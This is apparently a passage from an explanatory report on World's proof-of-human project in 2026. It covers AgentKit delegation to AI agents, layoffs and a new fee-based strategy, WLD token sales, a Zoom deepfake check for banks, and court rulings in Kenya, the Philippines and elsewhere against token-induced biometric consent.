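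In March, World had also launched a beta of AgentKit, which lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its owner's behalf. AgentKit works with x402, Coinbase and Cloudflare's payment protocol for AI agents, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*.

Suppose a ticket site allows two tickets per person, and Marta, the user from Buenos Aires, sends an agent to buy hers. The agent presents proof that a unique human is behind it, and the site sells it two tickets. If she sends fifty agents, the site can detect that they all act for the same person and still sell her only two. A site that blocked all bots would have turned away even the first agent. The notes to Sada's 2026 podcast include the same argument against blocking all bots, along with the claim that a verified human stays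 accountable for everything an agent does.

Marta is accountable only in a limited sense. The site can shut her out, but it cannot easily pursue her for a debt because it does not know her name. Delegation may also worsen a problem critics pointed out in 2023, that people could sell their World IDs. An owner who can delegate a proof might rent it to a stranger's bot without handing over the phone.

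### Charging companies

In June 2026, Tools for Humanity emailed its staff about layoffs. TechSpot, citing Business Insider, reported that the email described a shift in strategy and operating priorities, and that the company, thought to employ more than 500 people, did not disclose how many would go. PitchBook, a firm that tracks private companies, valued the company at around $2.5 billion.

The company set out its new strategy in a blog post called "The Simple Plan". Apps would pay a fee to verify people, and users would still pay nothing. Sada had raised the possibility of such fees in early 2024, and the business now depended on them. The company would concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, shrink its operations in most other markets, and adapt the Orb so that people could scan themselves. A self-service Orb needs fewer of the local operators whom Sada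 had praised for their creativity.

This was a sharp change from November, when he had told theCUBE that the company was deploying Orbs "in as many countries as fast as we can". Lisbon, Kuala Lumpur and Buenos Aires, the three cities he had cited as successes, are all outside the five chosen countries. Argentina had supplied a third of all World IDs in 2024. The many scans had evidently not produced enough revenue, and the company went looking for customers in the countries where the banks and software firms were.

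Investors were still buying tokens in July 2026, when the World Foundation sold $52.5 million of WLD that buyers could not resell for a year, according to The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup*. Pantera Capital led the sale, and Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, wrote that the money would help expand World ID across Zoom, Tinder and DocuSign. The sale brought the project's total funding to about $492.5 million, including about $240 million of venture capital and $200 million from earlier token sales. The Foundation said it wanted fees from apps to eventually cover its costs. Small holders had done badly. By October, WLD had fallen about 95% from its peak, Torpey reported.

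### An Orb at the office

World launched its first product for a particular industry on 18 October 2026. Blania presented it at Money20/20, a financial technology conference. The package for banks and other financial firms combines the World ID app, the tools for AI agents and a deepfake check for Zoom calls. All three parts already existed, as Abrams (2026) reported in *World launches World ID suite for banks*, although the Zoom check was now leaving a limited beta. World did not name any bank using the package.

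The Zoom check compares three pictures of a face. The first is the image the Orb took at enrolment, which carries the Orb's digital signature and stays on the user's phone. The second is a selfie taken on the phone just before the check, and the third comes from the video call. If all three match, a badge that everyone on the call can see appears on the person's video. A fraudster with a deepfake of a finance director could imitate the face in the video, but would also need the director's phone and a live face that matched the Orb's picture.

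World advertised the check by citing the case of Arup, an engineering firm where an employee transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after a call on which everyone else was a deepfake. The check would probably have helped if the employee had known to expect a badge. But after one successful check, the badge stays on a Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. Someone who took over the account during that time might get the badge too.

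A World ID holds no name, so the badge shows only that the face on the call belongs to the person an Orb once scanned. The name comes from the Zoom account, and the employer has to make sure that the account belongs to the right person. Jeff John Roberts therefore overstated what the badge shows when he wrote in Fortune's newsletter *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (2026) that it signals that people are who they claim to be.

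World offered to put Orbs in its clients' offices so that employees could enrol at work. Its first partners included Bain Capital, VanEck Funds and Pantera Capital. Pantera had led the July token sale, and Bain's cryptocurrency arm had bought WLD in that sale and in a $135 million sale in May 2025. Investors often try the products of companies they back, so these partnerships are little evidence of whether an unconnected bank would pay.

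Sada spoke to Fortune for the launch, still as chief product officer. He compared the public's reaction to the Orb with its reaction to Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader, which people also took time to trust. The comparison favors the Orb, since Touch ID came in a phone that people already wanted. "People understand you don't have to give Sam or any of us your photo," he said, adding that everything was open source and open to audit. He also said, in a remark that Torpey quoted, that 90% of the cryptocurrency world was "BS" and the other 10% "profound", though his own company had drawn crowds with free tokens a few years earlier.

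### The courts and the free tokens

Those tokens were still causing legal trouble. Kenya had been the best support for Sada's prediction that governments would "relax" once they had investigated. But in May 2025 its High Court ruled that the project had used WLD to induce people to consent to scans, and ordered the project to erase the biometric data collected there, Torpey reported. Indonesia suspended the project the same month. In October the Philippines' privacy commission ordered it to stop, ruling that the tokens were an "undue influence" that invalidated users' consent. Prosecutors in São Paulo sued for R$240 million in July 2026.

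Blania had defended the tokens at the San Francisco event in 2024, saying they were an automatic payment to every member of the network rather than compensation for a scan. The difference is slight for somebody who needs money, because people must have the scan to join as verified members. That financial pressure to be scanned was decisive in the Kenyan and Philippine decisions, and better encryption would not have changed them.

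The new strategy may ease the problem, since a bank employee in New York is unlikely to enrol for a few dollars' worth of WLD. But it could also replace financial pressure with pressure from employers, since employees may find it hard to refuse a scan their boss has arranged. Regulators have pushed back in two of the plan's five countries, Germany and South Korea, according to Biometric Update.
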